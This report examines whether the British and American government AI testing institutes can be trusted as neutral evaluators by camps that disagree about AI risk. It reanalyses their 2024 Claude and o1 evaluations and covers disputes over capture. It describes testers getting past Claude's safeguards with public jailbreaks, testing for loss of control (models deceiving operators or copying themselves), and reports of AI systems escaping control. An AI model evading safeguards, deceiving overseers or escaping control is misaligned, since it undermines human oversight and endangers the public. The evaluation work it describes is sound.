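# Government AI safety institutes as evaluators: are the British and American testers trusted by people who disagree about AI risk?

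## What are these institutes, and who would have to trust them?

The AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the United States are small government bodies that test advanced AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both took the name AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when the American one was created and the British one replaced a taskforce the government had launched that April. They test whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and how well the safeguards against such help work. If the developer agrees, they test the model before its public release.

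The British body has had two names since November 2023, and its usual short name, UK AISI, fits both. The American body has been called US AISI, then CAISI, then CAISSI, and this report uses "the US centre" for all three. Both are state evaluators, which test models themselves, whereas a regulator can order companies to act.

People who follow AI disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe, partly over facts that tests could provide evidence about. A government laboratory with no product to sell seems a plausible judge of those facts. Whether the British and American institutes can fill that role depends on how good their tests are and on whether people who disagree about the risk will accept the results.

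### Testing a model before release

In a pre-deployment evaluation, outsiders test a model before its developer releases it to the public. The developer gives the testers access to the finished model or a late version of it. The testers set it tasks with a known answer or a clear mark of success, such as laboratory questions that a working virologist would find hard or a practice network to break into. They may also give the same tasks to an existing model, called the reference model, because a score of 60% means little without a score from a model people can already use.

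Separately, the testers try to get past the safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from answering harmful requests. A model may be able to explain something dangerous but refuse to, and that refusal may be easy or hard to get around, so tests of capabilities and tests of safeguards measure different things. The findings go to the developer and sometimes to the public. The developer then decides whether to fix anything and when to release the model.

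The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), by the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, summarises early tests that its staff ran that April on models already on the market. The tests covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the models' ability to act on their own. In some areas the models gave knowledge that could be used for good or harm, and in others they struggled. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get past a safeguard, worked. Hogarth added that the institute had also tested one frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) before its release, but he did not name it.

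Such tests are better evidence that a model can do something than that it can't. If a tester fails to get a model to break into a network, a more skilled tester with more time might still have managed it. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) conceded this at the start. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which DSIT laid before Parliament, warned that evaluations might not find the limits of what a model can do, or establish that its safeguards work.

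The same paper contains most of the case for government testing. A developer earns nothing from a model it doesn't release, so it has an interest in reporting that the model is safe enough. In 2023 the companies that built the strongest models also ran most of the evaluations of them, and DSIT pointed out that neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify the results. The companies had no common standard of quality either. The UK government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, summed this up by saying that developers should not be "marking their own homework".

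A further reason applies only to governments, which keep secret the knowledge needed for some tests. To judge whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work, a tester has to know how to make one. A university or charity might be unable to judge them, even if it were as free of commercial pressure as a ministry.

Even so, the British government has reasons to prefer some results to others. DSIT also wrote that safer AI would allow wider adoption in Britain and help the country seize the benefits. The launch press release included warm statements from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies whose models the institute would test. A doubter could take those statements as a sign that the companies were willing to submit to scrutiny, or that they did not expect it to hurt.

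### From a taskforce to two institutes

The British government launched its institute in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2023), and soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The department had one AI researcher when Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair that June. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a permanent institute on 26 October 2023. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet fully understand, and proposed a testing body instead. The institute opened on 2 November, at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety at the summit. A smaller group of 11 countries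 and the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety testing. Hogarth attributed the companies' later engagement with pre-deployment tests to that agreement.

The American institute was created at about the same time. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, promised in the British press release that the two would work "in lockstep". President Biden had directed her department to set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), partly to carry out duties his executive order on AI gave the department, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. NIST is a measurement agency that keeps the country's reference weights and atomic clocks and writes technical standards it has no power to enforce.

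The names then changed, as follows.

| Body | Name | From |
|---|---|---|
| British | Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 |
| British | Frontier AI Taskforce | later in 2023 |
| British | AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 |
| British | AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 |
| American | US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) | November 2023 |
| American | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 |
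| American | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | autumn 2026 |

The two dates in 2025 come from the governments' own announcements, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* and a staff bulletin from NIST (2025). The exact date of the latest American name is less clear, but it was in use by 12 October 2026, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). About two weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that agencies only partly obeyed the order. UK AISI has kept its name since 2025, but responsibility for it moved in July 2026 to the Cabinet Office, the department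 that supports the prime minister, according to Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*.

### No power to compel or to block

Neither body can block a release or make a company submit a model for testing. The British government decided this from the outset. DSIT told Parliament that the institute was not a regulator, would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not declare any system "safe".

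The American position is much the same. NIST's current page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, which it arranges through "voluntary agreements" with developers. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, was blunter in May 2025, a week before he announced the change to CAISI. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that he imagined a place where people could ask whether anyone had checked a model, and then said, "we're not going to regulate it."

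*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, contrasts AI testing with car testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and uses it to set national standards. AI companies share details of their models with the US centre because they volunteered to under Biden. In September 2026, Trump asked them for more, in the form of "tremendous self-policing", after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control.

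The two institutes can achieve things only by persuading someone, such as a developer who could repair a safeguard, a minister who could propose a law, or a member of the public wondering whether alarm about AI is justified. People can obey a regulator even if they think its judgment is poor, but nobody has to act on a test report they don't believe.

### Four camps

Michelle Donelan, the minister who signed the foreword to DSIT's paper, acknowledged that people disagreed about whether some AI risks existed. She hoped the institute would move the discussion from speculation towards evidence. The people in that discussion fall roughly into four camps.

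Pessimists think advanced AI could well cause a catastrophe, and want development slowed or tightly controlled. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, speaks for many of them. In May 2023 it published a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, whose signatories included hundreds of professors and several heads of AI companies. The most prominent pessimist in American politics is now Senator Bernie Sanders, who in early December 2026 called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as Giella reported. Pessimists want a tester that looks for the worst case. DSIT's original list of priorities included loss of control, meaning whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself to other machines or adapt to attempts to stop it. Many pessimists would also want a bad result to have consequences, so a body without legal power is bound to disappoint them.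 They have reason to be wary of good results too, since a test that finds nothing may have been too weak.

Optimists such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, think that catastrophic risk is overstated and that restraint does more harm than good. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down would cause deaths. An optimist can accept a tester that measures demonstrable harm, compares it with what a search engine or an older model already makes possible, and leaves the decision to the company. Lutnick's description of the American centre comes close to this, as does the centre's stated focus on "demonstrable risks", for which NIST gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

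Present-harms critics worry mainly about harm that AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated corporate power. They include Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded her own research institute after Google forced her out, and the AI Now Institute in New York. They think a laboratory test before release comes too early, because a system that sorts job applicants or benefit claims does its damage in use. DSIT's 2023 plan partly addressed this concern by listing biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination as things to evaluate, in part after release and with data on real use. These critics would still ask who decided what to evaluate, and whether a tester that depends on companies' goodwill would ever examine the companies' power.

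The national-security camp judges AI mainly by what rival states, spies, hackers and armed forces can do with it. Its members include GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. They want testers who have security clearances and good contacts in the intelligence services, and they want foreign models tested as well as domestic ones. The US centre's duties closely match these wishes. They include assessing the systems of "adversary" countries and looking for backdoors, hidden ways in which a model's maker could misuse it.

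These are tendencies, and plenty of people share two of them or none. A senator may fear both Chinese AI and extinction, and a company head may sign a statement about extinction and keep building AI. UK AISI's advisory board also drew from more than one group. The three members Hogarth named in 2024 were the director of GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who has warned of catastrophe. The board had other members, so these three names do not show who was missing from it.

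It is hard to see how one tester could satisfy all four groups. Pessimists and present-harms critics want results published, while the national-security camp has good reason to keep the details of weapons tests secret. Giving the tester power to halt releases would win over many pessimists but lose most optimists. The groups even disagree about what to test, because staff who work on bioweapons have less time to examine biased hiring software.

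### Capture and the look of it

Each camp can suspect that another group has captured the tester. A captured public body serves one interest while claiming to serve the public. Economists first used the idea for regulators that ended up working for the industries they were supposed to police, but more groups could capture a state evaluator. An optimist may think that safety campaigners have taken it over, a pessimist may suspect the companies, and a critic focused on present harms may suspect the companies and the intelligence agencies together.

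A captured tester can bias its work as a whole while reporting every number correctly. It can choose which models to examine, which risks to look for, which reference model to compare with the new one, and which reports to publish. Capture is therefore hard to prove or disprove from the reports.

A tester is neutral in fact if its choices and findings would be the same whichever camp stood to gain, and neutral in appearance if people in the various camps think so. Honest testers may work under a name, a boss or a funder that makes half their readers discount them. Captured testers may enjoy a good reputation for years, which is arguably worse, because people then act on slanted findings. The Associated Press story, which ABC News carried under a headline about "independence concerns", shows how a tester can lose the appearance of neutrality first. The critics in it worry that the White House's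 new closeness to the US centre could lead to altered or muted findings, and that worry can reduce readers' trust in the centre before anyone has changed a finding.

Whether people believe the results is a separate question. A pessimist might accept that UK AISI is entirely fair and still doubt a reassuring report because she thinks today's tests are too crude to detect the dangers she fears. An optimist might think the same testers are alarmist but believe them when they demonstrate a working attack, because he can see that it works.

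### What suspicion does to a report

A little arithmetic shows how much damage suspicion can do. All the figures here are invented for illustration.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is dangerous, and she trusts a tester to say "dangerous" for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If the tester assessed 200 models, half of them dangerous, it would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous models and 10 of the 100 harmless ones. Since 90 of the 100 flagged models would be dangerous, a report of "dangerous" should raise her estimate from 50% to 90%.

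Now suppose she suspects the tester of alarmism. She still thinks it catches 90 of the 100 dangerous models, but she believes it would also flag 60 of the harmless ones. Only 90 of the 150 flagged models would then be dangerous, so the same report leaves her only 60% confident that the model is dangerous. Her belief about false alarms limits how much the report can persuade her, even if the tester's actual record is spotless.

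A tester with a suspected leaning is most persuasive when its findings go against that leaning. If the suspect tester says "safe", it would clear 40 of the harmless models and only 10 of the dangerous ones, so 40 of the 50 cleared models are harmless. Her confidence that the model is safe rises from 50% to 80%. If she thinks an alarmist tester at least misses very little, flagging 99 of the 100 dangerous models, its all-clear would leave her about 98% confident, which is more than the 90% she would get from the tester she trusts.

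Readers with opposite suspicions will also draw different conclusions from the same report. Suppose a second reader, like the first, starts at 50%, but thinks the tester is beholden to the industry and would flag only 40 of the dangerous models and 10 of the harmless ones. A report of "dangerous" raises his estimate to 80%, but raises the first reader's only to 60%.

Suspicion of the tester can remove nearly all of a report's effect on someone who already doubts the danger. An optimist who puts the chance of danger at 10% would raise it to 50% after a warning from a tester he trusts, but only to about 14% after the same warning from one he considers alarmist.

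Real reports are messier than this. UK AISI does not issue verdicts of "safe", so the nearest equivalent is a report that found nothing alarming, and few readers work out percentages. But the direction of the effect does not depend on the exact numbers. A reader who believes that safety campaigners run UK AISI would learn most from a report that plays down a danger, while one who believes that the US centre exists to help American companies would learn most from a report that finds an American model dangerous.

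## What did the 2024 joint tests of Claude and o1 find, and what could they settle?

In late 2024 the two institutes published the results of two joint pre-deployment evaluations, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and one of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Under their agreements with the developers, the institutes shared initial findings with each company before the release. The public got a summary and a long technical report on 19 November for Claude and on 18 December for o1, after the models were already available.

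The word "joint" slightly overstates how closely the American and British teams worked together on the Claude and o1 tests. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* calls the tests "separate but complementary". The teams discussed methods and findings, but for the most part neither repeated the other's measurements. In a memorandum announced by the US Department of Commerce earlier in 2024, Raimondo and Donelan had set out plans to align the two countries' methods and run at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. The exercise that best fits that plan took place in October and November, when American, British and Singaporean teams ran the same three public test sets on Meta's Llama 3.1 and recorded the choices they made along the way, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

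### How the testers divided the work

The testers used four methods on Claude, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. In question answering, another model usually graded the replies and a person who knew the answers checked the grading. In agent tasks, the testers gave the model a goal and some software tools and let it work until it succeeded or ran out of steps. In qualitative probing, an expert watched the model work and sometimes helped it. In red teaming, which the o1 exercise left out, the testers tried to get past the safeguards.

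Most of the headline numbers come from agent tasks. The testers' software sent the model a task description, a list of tools and a record of everything that had happened so far. The model replied with a command, which the software ran on an isolated virtual computer. The software then added the output to the record and sent it all back to the model. In the American hacking test, a model had up to 100 messages per attempt and ten attempts per task. A task counted as solved if any attempt worked, because an attacker who can see whether a break-in succeeded can keep trying.

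Both institutes tested the models' ability at hacking and software development. US AISI relied mainly on public test sets, including Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking challenges that Stanford researchers took from professional competitions. UK AISI used 47 hacking challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately, and 14 families of software and reasoning tasks, just over half of them adapted from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Private tasks are less likely to turn up in a model's training data, but they are harder for an outsider to check.

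The testers compared the upgraded Claude with its earlier version, from June 2024, and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with GPT-4o, o1-preview and both versions of Claude. Not every test included all of these reference models. In November, for instance, the British testers compared the upgraded Claude's hacking scores only with those of its predecessor and GPT-4o.

Other parts of the US government helped US AISI test o1. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the models' hacking attempts. They gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the models might manage in real operations. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The published hacking results are the automated scores, and the technical report does not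 set out the specialists' opinions separately. For the British safeguards tests on Claude, the Home Office suggested some of the harmful requests.

| Test | Run by | Upgraded Claude, November | Best reference model, November | o1, December | Best reference model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level | UK AISI | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
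| Hacking, apprentice level | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US AISI | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the machine-learning row, 0% means no improvement to the model and 100% means the best result a human had achieved. An "apprentice" has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience, and a "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who is new to the field.

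All of these scores are now out of date. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put models' average success on apprentice-level tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. By 2026, the institute was testing models on whole simulated company networks.

### Eighteen tasks against fourteen

The American hacking result for o1 looks like the clearest sign in the table that a new model could do more than the models already available. The o1 model solved 18 of the 40 challenges, while the two best reference models, the upgraded Claude and o1-preview, solved 14 each.

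In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved. Its results differed from upgraded Claude's on only four of the 40 challenges, all of which o1 solved and Claude did not. On the other 36, the two models either both succeeded or both failed, so only four challenges provide evidence about whether o1 would also beat upgraded Claude on another 40 of the same kind.

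A sign test treats each of the four challenges on which the models differed as a coin toss. If the models were equally good, o1 would win all four with probability 1 in 16. A two-sided test also counts the equally lopsided result of Claude winning all four, so equally good models would produce a split this uneven one time in eight (p = 0.125). Researchers usually call a difference significant only if p is below 0.05. With no losses, o1 would have needed six wins to reach that threshold, for which p is about 0.03.

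Even the clean sweep depended on a single attempt. One of the 18 challenges o1 solved was a web challenge it got right in only one of ten attempts, while upgraded Claude solved it in six. If that one attempt had failed, the challenges solved by only one model would have split four to one in o1's favor, and p would have been 0.375.

The sign test does not rule out a real advantage for o1. The three challenges that only o1 solved were all in cryptography. It solved one of them in all ten attempts, while the four reference models failed in all 40 of theirs, a difference very unlikely to be luck. It succeeded three times on the second and once on the third. So o1 could do at least one task that the other models, set up in this way, could not, but 40 challenges were too few to show whether it was better at hacking overall.

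None of the models solved a challenge that had taken the first human team longer than 75 minutes, and the hardest had taken almost 25 hours.

### Why the British result points the other way

In the British test at apprentice level, o1 scored 36% and upgraded Claude scored 46%. A month earlier, the American and British results had differed in the opposite way, with upgraded Claude slightly behind the best reference model in the American test and ahead in the British one.

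The British percentages are based on very few tasks. UK AISI rated 14 tasks at apprentice level in November and 13 in December. Claude's lead of 36% to 29% in November was five tasks to four, and its 46% in December was six tasks.

The 36% figure for o1 doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 13, since four would be 31% and five would be 38%. Elsewhere in the same technical report, o1's apprentice-level score is 46%, the same as upgraded Claude's. Its score on the apprentice tasks that involved finding vulnerabilities was 36%, so someone may have copied that number into the wrong place. The summary on NIST's website still has 36%, although NIST last updated the page in February 2025. If 46% is correct, the British result was a tie, and much of the apparent conflict between the two countries' results disappears.

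The two institutes also measured different skills. Cryptography made up 15 of the 40 American challenges, and o1 gained its lead there. UK AISI sorted its tasks by other skills, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, working across a network and handling operating systems. On the vulnerability tasks, o1 solved none that every reference model had failed. Both sets of results could be right, because a model can be unusually good at breaking ciphers and no better than its rivals at breaking into machines.

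Problems with the setup may also have held o1 back. The institutes received an early version that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and a hacking agent can't make progress if it writes its commands in the wrong format. Both teams adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but some of the problem remained. UK AISI judged that o1's scores on the individual hacking skills were within the margin of error of the best reference models.

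### The same model, a month later

The institutes tested the upgraded Claude twice, first as the new model and then as a reference model for o1. The repeat also works as a check on their own measurements, though they did not present it that way.

Claude's result in the American hacking test changed little, from 13 challenges solved to 14. Its British apprentice-level score rose from 36% to 46%. On a British software task that asks the model to build a fake copy of Anthropic's own service that steals users' access keys, its success rate rose from 20% to 60%. Its score on the American machine-learning tasks fell from 57% to just under 49%, slightly behind o1-preview, the best reference model in December. Under the same conditions, Claude and o1 were practically equal on these tasks, but anyone who compared o1's 48% with Claude's 57% from November would have concluded that OpenAI's new model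 was clearly worse.

The institutes did not explain the drop, and a task missing from the December results cannot be the reason. In the technical reports, the November average covers nine tasks. The December text also refers to nine, but the results list only eight, omitting a house-price prediction task. Without that task, Claude's November average would have been 58%.

The rules also changed between the two exercises. In November, US AISI and UK AISI gave each model five attempts per task, with up to 60 messages and, in principle, ten hours of running time for its tools. In December they gave each model ten attempts and 100 messages, but only two hours of tool time. Other models also did worse under the new rules. On the eight tasks common to both exercises, the earlier Claude fell from 44% to 30% and GPT-4o from 31% to 24%, so upgraded Claude's lower score was probably due to the conditions,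 not the model.

The shorter time limit could plausibly explain the lower scores. In November the earlier Claude had used the most tool time, averaging 89 minutes, followed by upgraded Claude with 73 and GPT-4o with 59. Their scores later fell in the same order, by about 14, 9 and 7 points. But three models are weak evidence of a pattern, and all three averages are well under two hours, so the limit may not have affected many attempts.

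The setup could also favour one company's models. For the first exercise, the testers tuned their agents to the two versions of Claude. They had good reason to do so, because they wanted the best chance of finding out if the new model was more dangerous than its rivals. But they warned that the tuning might produce arbitrary differences, especially small ones, between models.

The British software scores have a similar weakness. One of the seven task families in the software average, Bugged Tools, tests whether a model notices when a tool it is using is faulty. On these tasks, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and upgraded Claude in 72%. OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded in 73%, so o1's formatting trouble was probably at least partly to blame for its low score. Leaving Bugged Tools out of the average would cut o1's deficit to upgraded Claude from 17 percentage points to 12.

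The technical reports also contain some slips. In the Claude report, the best reference score on the machine-learning tasks is 48% in the summary of findings but 46% in the detailed results. The report gives GPT-4o's average on these tasks as 22.5%, but its nine task scores average 34%. These mistakes do not change any important conclusion, and they do not all favour one company. Readers can find them because the institutes chose to publish results task by task.

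### Biology and safeguards

To test the models on biology, US AISI used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work that PhD-level experts had already answered as a benchmark. Upgraded Claude did significantly worse than the experts on three of the five sets of questions, about as well on reading data tables and, with software tools, slightly better on interpreting DNA and protein sequences. The o1 model did worse than the experts on four sets and matched them on tables, though tools brought it close to them on sequences. On 33 questions about cloning DNA, o1 matched the experts when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer.

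Multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's ability, because it may rule out the wrong options without knowing the right one. US AISI checked for this with o1 by rewriting five kinds of question so that the models had to supply their own answers, and scores generally fell. Some of the errors were tiny. In one case, the automatic grader marked o1 wrong for giving a length of 380 instead of 379.

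These questions could not show whether either model could help someone make a biological weapon, which is presumably what the public most wanted to know. The Claude tests covered ordinary research skills and left out knowledge of weapons. After testing o1, US AISI remained uncertain how the model's scores might translate into real risk. It suggested studies in which people do laboratory work with a model's help, which would be slower and much more expensive.

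UK AISI also tested biology, but both times it wrote that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it found something alarming or nothing at all. Someone who suspects the institute of protecting the companies, or of exaggerating the danger, can't check that suspicion against the results.

The findings on safeguards were much clearer. Both institutes got past Claude's safeguards using jailbreaks that were public or needed little change, and US AISI succeeded in most cases. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person from getting answers to malicious requests. Both noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models. This is the most solid result in either exercise because it does not depend on a narrow gap between two models.

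How bad the failures were is still open to argument. US AISI used a model to grade, from 1 to 5, how helpful Claude's answers to harmful requests were. The grader was itself an unreleased, non-refusing version of the upgraded Claude. It gave the same grade as US AISI's staff on 32 of the 50 answers they had graded by hand, and was off by more than one point on only three.

There are no comparable published results for o1. The version the institutes tested lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release, and safeguards were not among the three areas the o1 report covered.

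### What the institutes declined to claim

Both technical reports open with a disclaimer that the findings are preliminary and partial, and that readers should not take them as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes attributed this to limited time and resources and to methods that were still changing. They expected ordinary users to discover techniques that the testers had missed. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a rich or patient attacker might have got more out of the same model.

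The reported margins of error cover only part of the uncertainty. A score of 45% on 40 tasks had a standard error of eight percentage points, which mainly reflects the chance that different tasks would have produced a different score. It does not account for how the model would have scored if the testers had built a better agent around it. UK AISI tried only one agent design and said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking ability. Most of its tasks were at the two lowest skill levels. Two were at expert level, and none required the skills of a state's hackers.

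It is also unclear how close the tested o1 was to the released model. In its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's safety tests, OpenAI (2024) wrote only that the institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model" and left out their results. OpenAI also wrote that o1 had become better at following formats and instructions between a near-final version and the release. The institutes had struggled with roughly these formatting and instruction-following problems, so the released model may well have scored higher.

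METR had the same problem when it tested o1 for OpenAI. It estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, often because the model used its tools incorrectly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter as thezvi, quoted that estimate in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, published a few days before the institutes' report. He objected that such tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, whereas anyone deciding whether it is safe needs an upper bound. A lower score for o1 would not have answered his objection, because the institutes' caveats would have applied to that score too.

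### How readers used the results

Mowshowitz, a pessimist about AI risk, had hoped that both institutes got a full chance to test the released version of o1, and wrote that it would be "very bad" if they had not. The report that followed gave him little reassurance, because it described an early version with known faults.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that wanted stricter oversight of AI, was alarmed that Claude could do expert-level work on DNA sequences while its safeguards failed against public jailbreaks. It argued that such a failure would lead to a recall in any other industry, and it wanted Congress to give US AISI formal legal authority. The group reported both findings correctly but left out that Claude had done significantly worse than the experts on most of the other biology questions. It also treated the limits of the testing as further cause for worry,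 arguing that real users would find more ways past the safeguards.

An optimist could have found reassurance in the same documents. The institutes found that, overall, o1 performed largely on a par with models already on the market, except in cryptography. He could argue that if those models had not caused a disaster, there was little reason to expect one from o1. But he would be relying on tests of the same faulty version of o1 that worried Mowshowitz.

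The joint tests offered very little to people concerned mainly with present harms. Neither exercise measured discrimination, invasion of privacy or the effects of AI decisions on the people subject to them, although DSIT's original plan had included such harms. The tests were more useful to people concerned with national security, because hacking and biology were two of the main subjects and American intelligence and security staff had helped with the work.

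*Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, an article in the business magazine Raconteur, treated the two joint tests as a comparison of suppliers and told companies to consider the findings when choosing one. The institutes had written that their scores could not be used to compare models' capabilities reliably. The article also reported that o1 did worse than GPT-4o at reasoning and coding. But in the British tests, the models that beat o1 in those areas were upgraded Claude and o1-preview, and on the American machine-learning tasks GPT-4o scored half as much as o1. The article said Claude was far ahead of other models in biological research, whereas US AISI had found it comparable to them.

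## Were the institutes captured by safety advocates?

In April 2024, Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at US AISI, which made him responsible for designing and running its tests. The month before, VentureBeat had reported that scientists and other staff at NIST were threatening to resign over his expected appointment because they feared that his ties to effective altruism could compromise the institute's objectivity.

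Critics who say that "safety advocates" captured the institutes usually mean effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the most important things anyone can do. Some reach that conclusion through longtermism, the view that humanity's long-term future should take priority. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has funded a good deal of research on the subject. The movement's reputation suffered when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in a fraud scandal.

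VentureBeat attributed the threats to "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation. It did not say whether those sources worked at NIST, or how many people had threatened to leave. Part of the complaint was about procedure. One source said managers had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without telling staff, and Raimondo herself reportedly chose him. A NIST scientist could resent being bypassed in this way regardless of Christiano's views on AI.

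### Christiano's estimates and his record

Critics often cited Christiano's estimates of catastrophe, sometimes inaccurately. When he got the job, SiliconANGLE (2024) recalled that he had told a podcast there was a "50/50 chance of doom". *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a March 2024 opinion piece in The Daily Beast, changed this to a coin flip on whether AI would eradicate humanity.

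*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces his written estimates, which are lower and more detailed. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building very powerful AI. That includes 22 percentage points for an AI takeover, 9 for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15 for other kinds of lasting damage. He put the chance that most humans would die within those ten years at 20%, less than half the "coin flip". That would hardly reassure an optimist, since even 20% makes him a pessimist by any reasonable standard.

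The case for appointing him was his technical record, since few people were better qualified to run a pre-deployment evaluation. According to his official biography, NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), he ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and pioneered work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and launched a project there to test companies' models from outside, which became METR.

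Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano to VentureBeat, calling him "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers that Biden's executive order had assigned to NIST. Christiano's degrees are in mathematics and computer science, so his record supports that description better for testing AI models than for judging weapons. Kaushik also understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive about measuring "hypothetical risks", and he hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out her best people.

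Christiano was one of the institute's seven leaders. According to NIST, the four whom Raimondo announced with him were a lawyer who had managed operations elsewhere in the Commerce Department, a Stanford political scientist, a former White House official and an anthropologist. Their official biographies don't mention effective altruism or AI catastrophe. This is evidence against the idea that one movement took over the whole institute, but it does less to answer the worry about the institute's results, because Christiano had the post with the most influence on the tests.

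### A research grant without a competition

Three Republicans and three Democrats on the House Science Committee had raised a related complaint months earlier, in a letter of 14 December 2023 to NIST's director about the research grants that the new institute planned to make. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023), they argued that findings in AI safety were often "self-referential" and had not benefited from expert criticism, and that the field disagreed even about its definitions.

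*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a Politico report, gives the fullest account of what prompted the letter. A spokeswoman for the committee's chairman said that NIST had told committee staff on 2 November that it planned to fund two outside groups, without any apparent competition or public notice. NIST then did not mention the plans at a public meeting about the institute on 17 November or in a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

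The lawmakers did not name either group. Politico identified one as the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, citing two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a major technology company. The spokeswoman would neither confirm nor deny it. One clue was a footnote in the letter that cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of work without academic peer review.

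RAND drew critics' attention because it seemed to be involved at every stage. It had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Its staff had helped extensively with the executive order that gave NIST its new duties, and if Politico's sources were right, it was now in line for a grant to help carry them out. Politico also counted RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, among the effective altruists. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions, so no money had yet been spent on the plan the lawmakers objected to.

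This is the most substantial of the early American complaints, because much of it would hold even if RAND had no connection to effective altruism. The lawmakers wanted NIST to hold AI safety research to the same standards as other government-funded science. The task-by-task results in the joint reports on Claude and o1 later partly met that demand.

### Senator Cruz and the National Review

In September 2024, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny asking for details of RAND's part in drafting the executive order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He pointed out that Matheny was one of five trustees of a body that oversees Anthropic, and that another RAND researcher had recently sat on OpenAI's board. But much of the letter concerned an older dispute over whether the Biden administration had censored social media. Cruz expected NIST to produce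 "woke" safety standards that would censor AI too.

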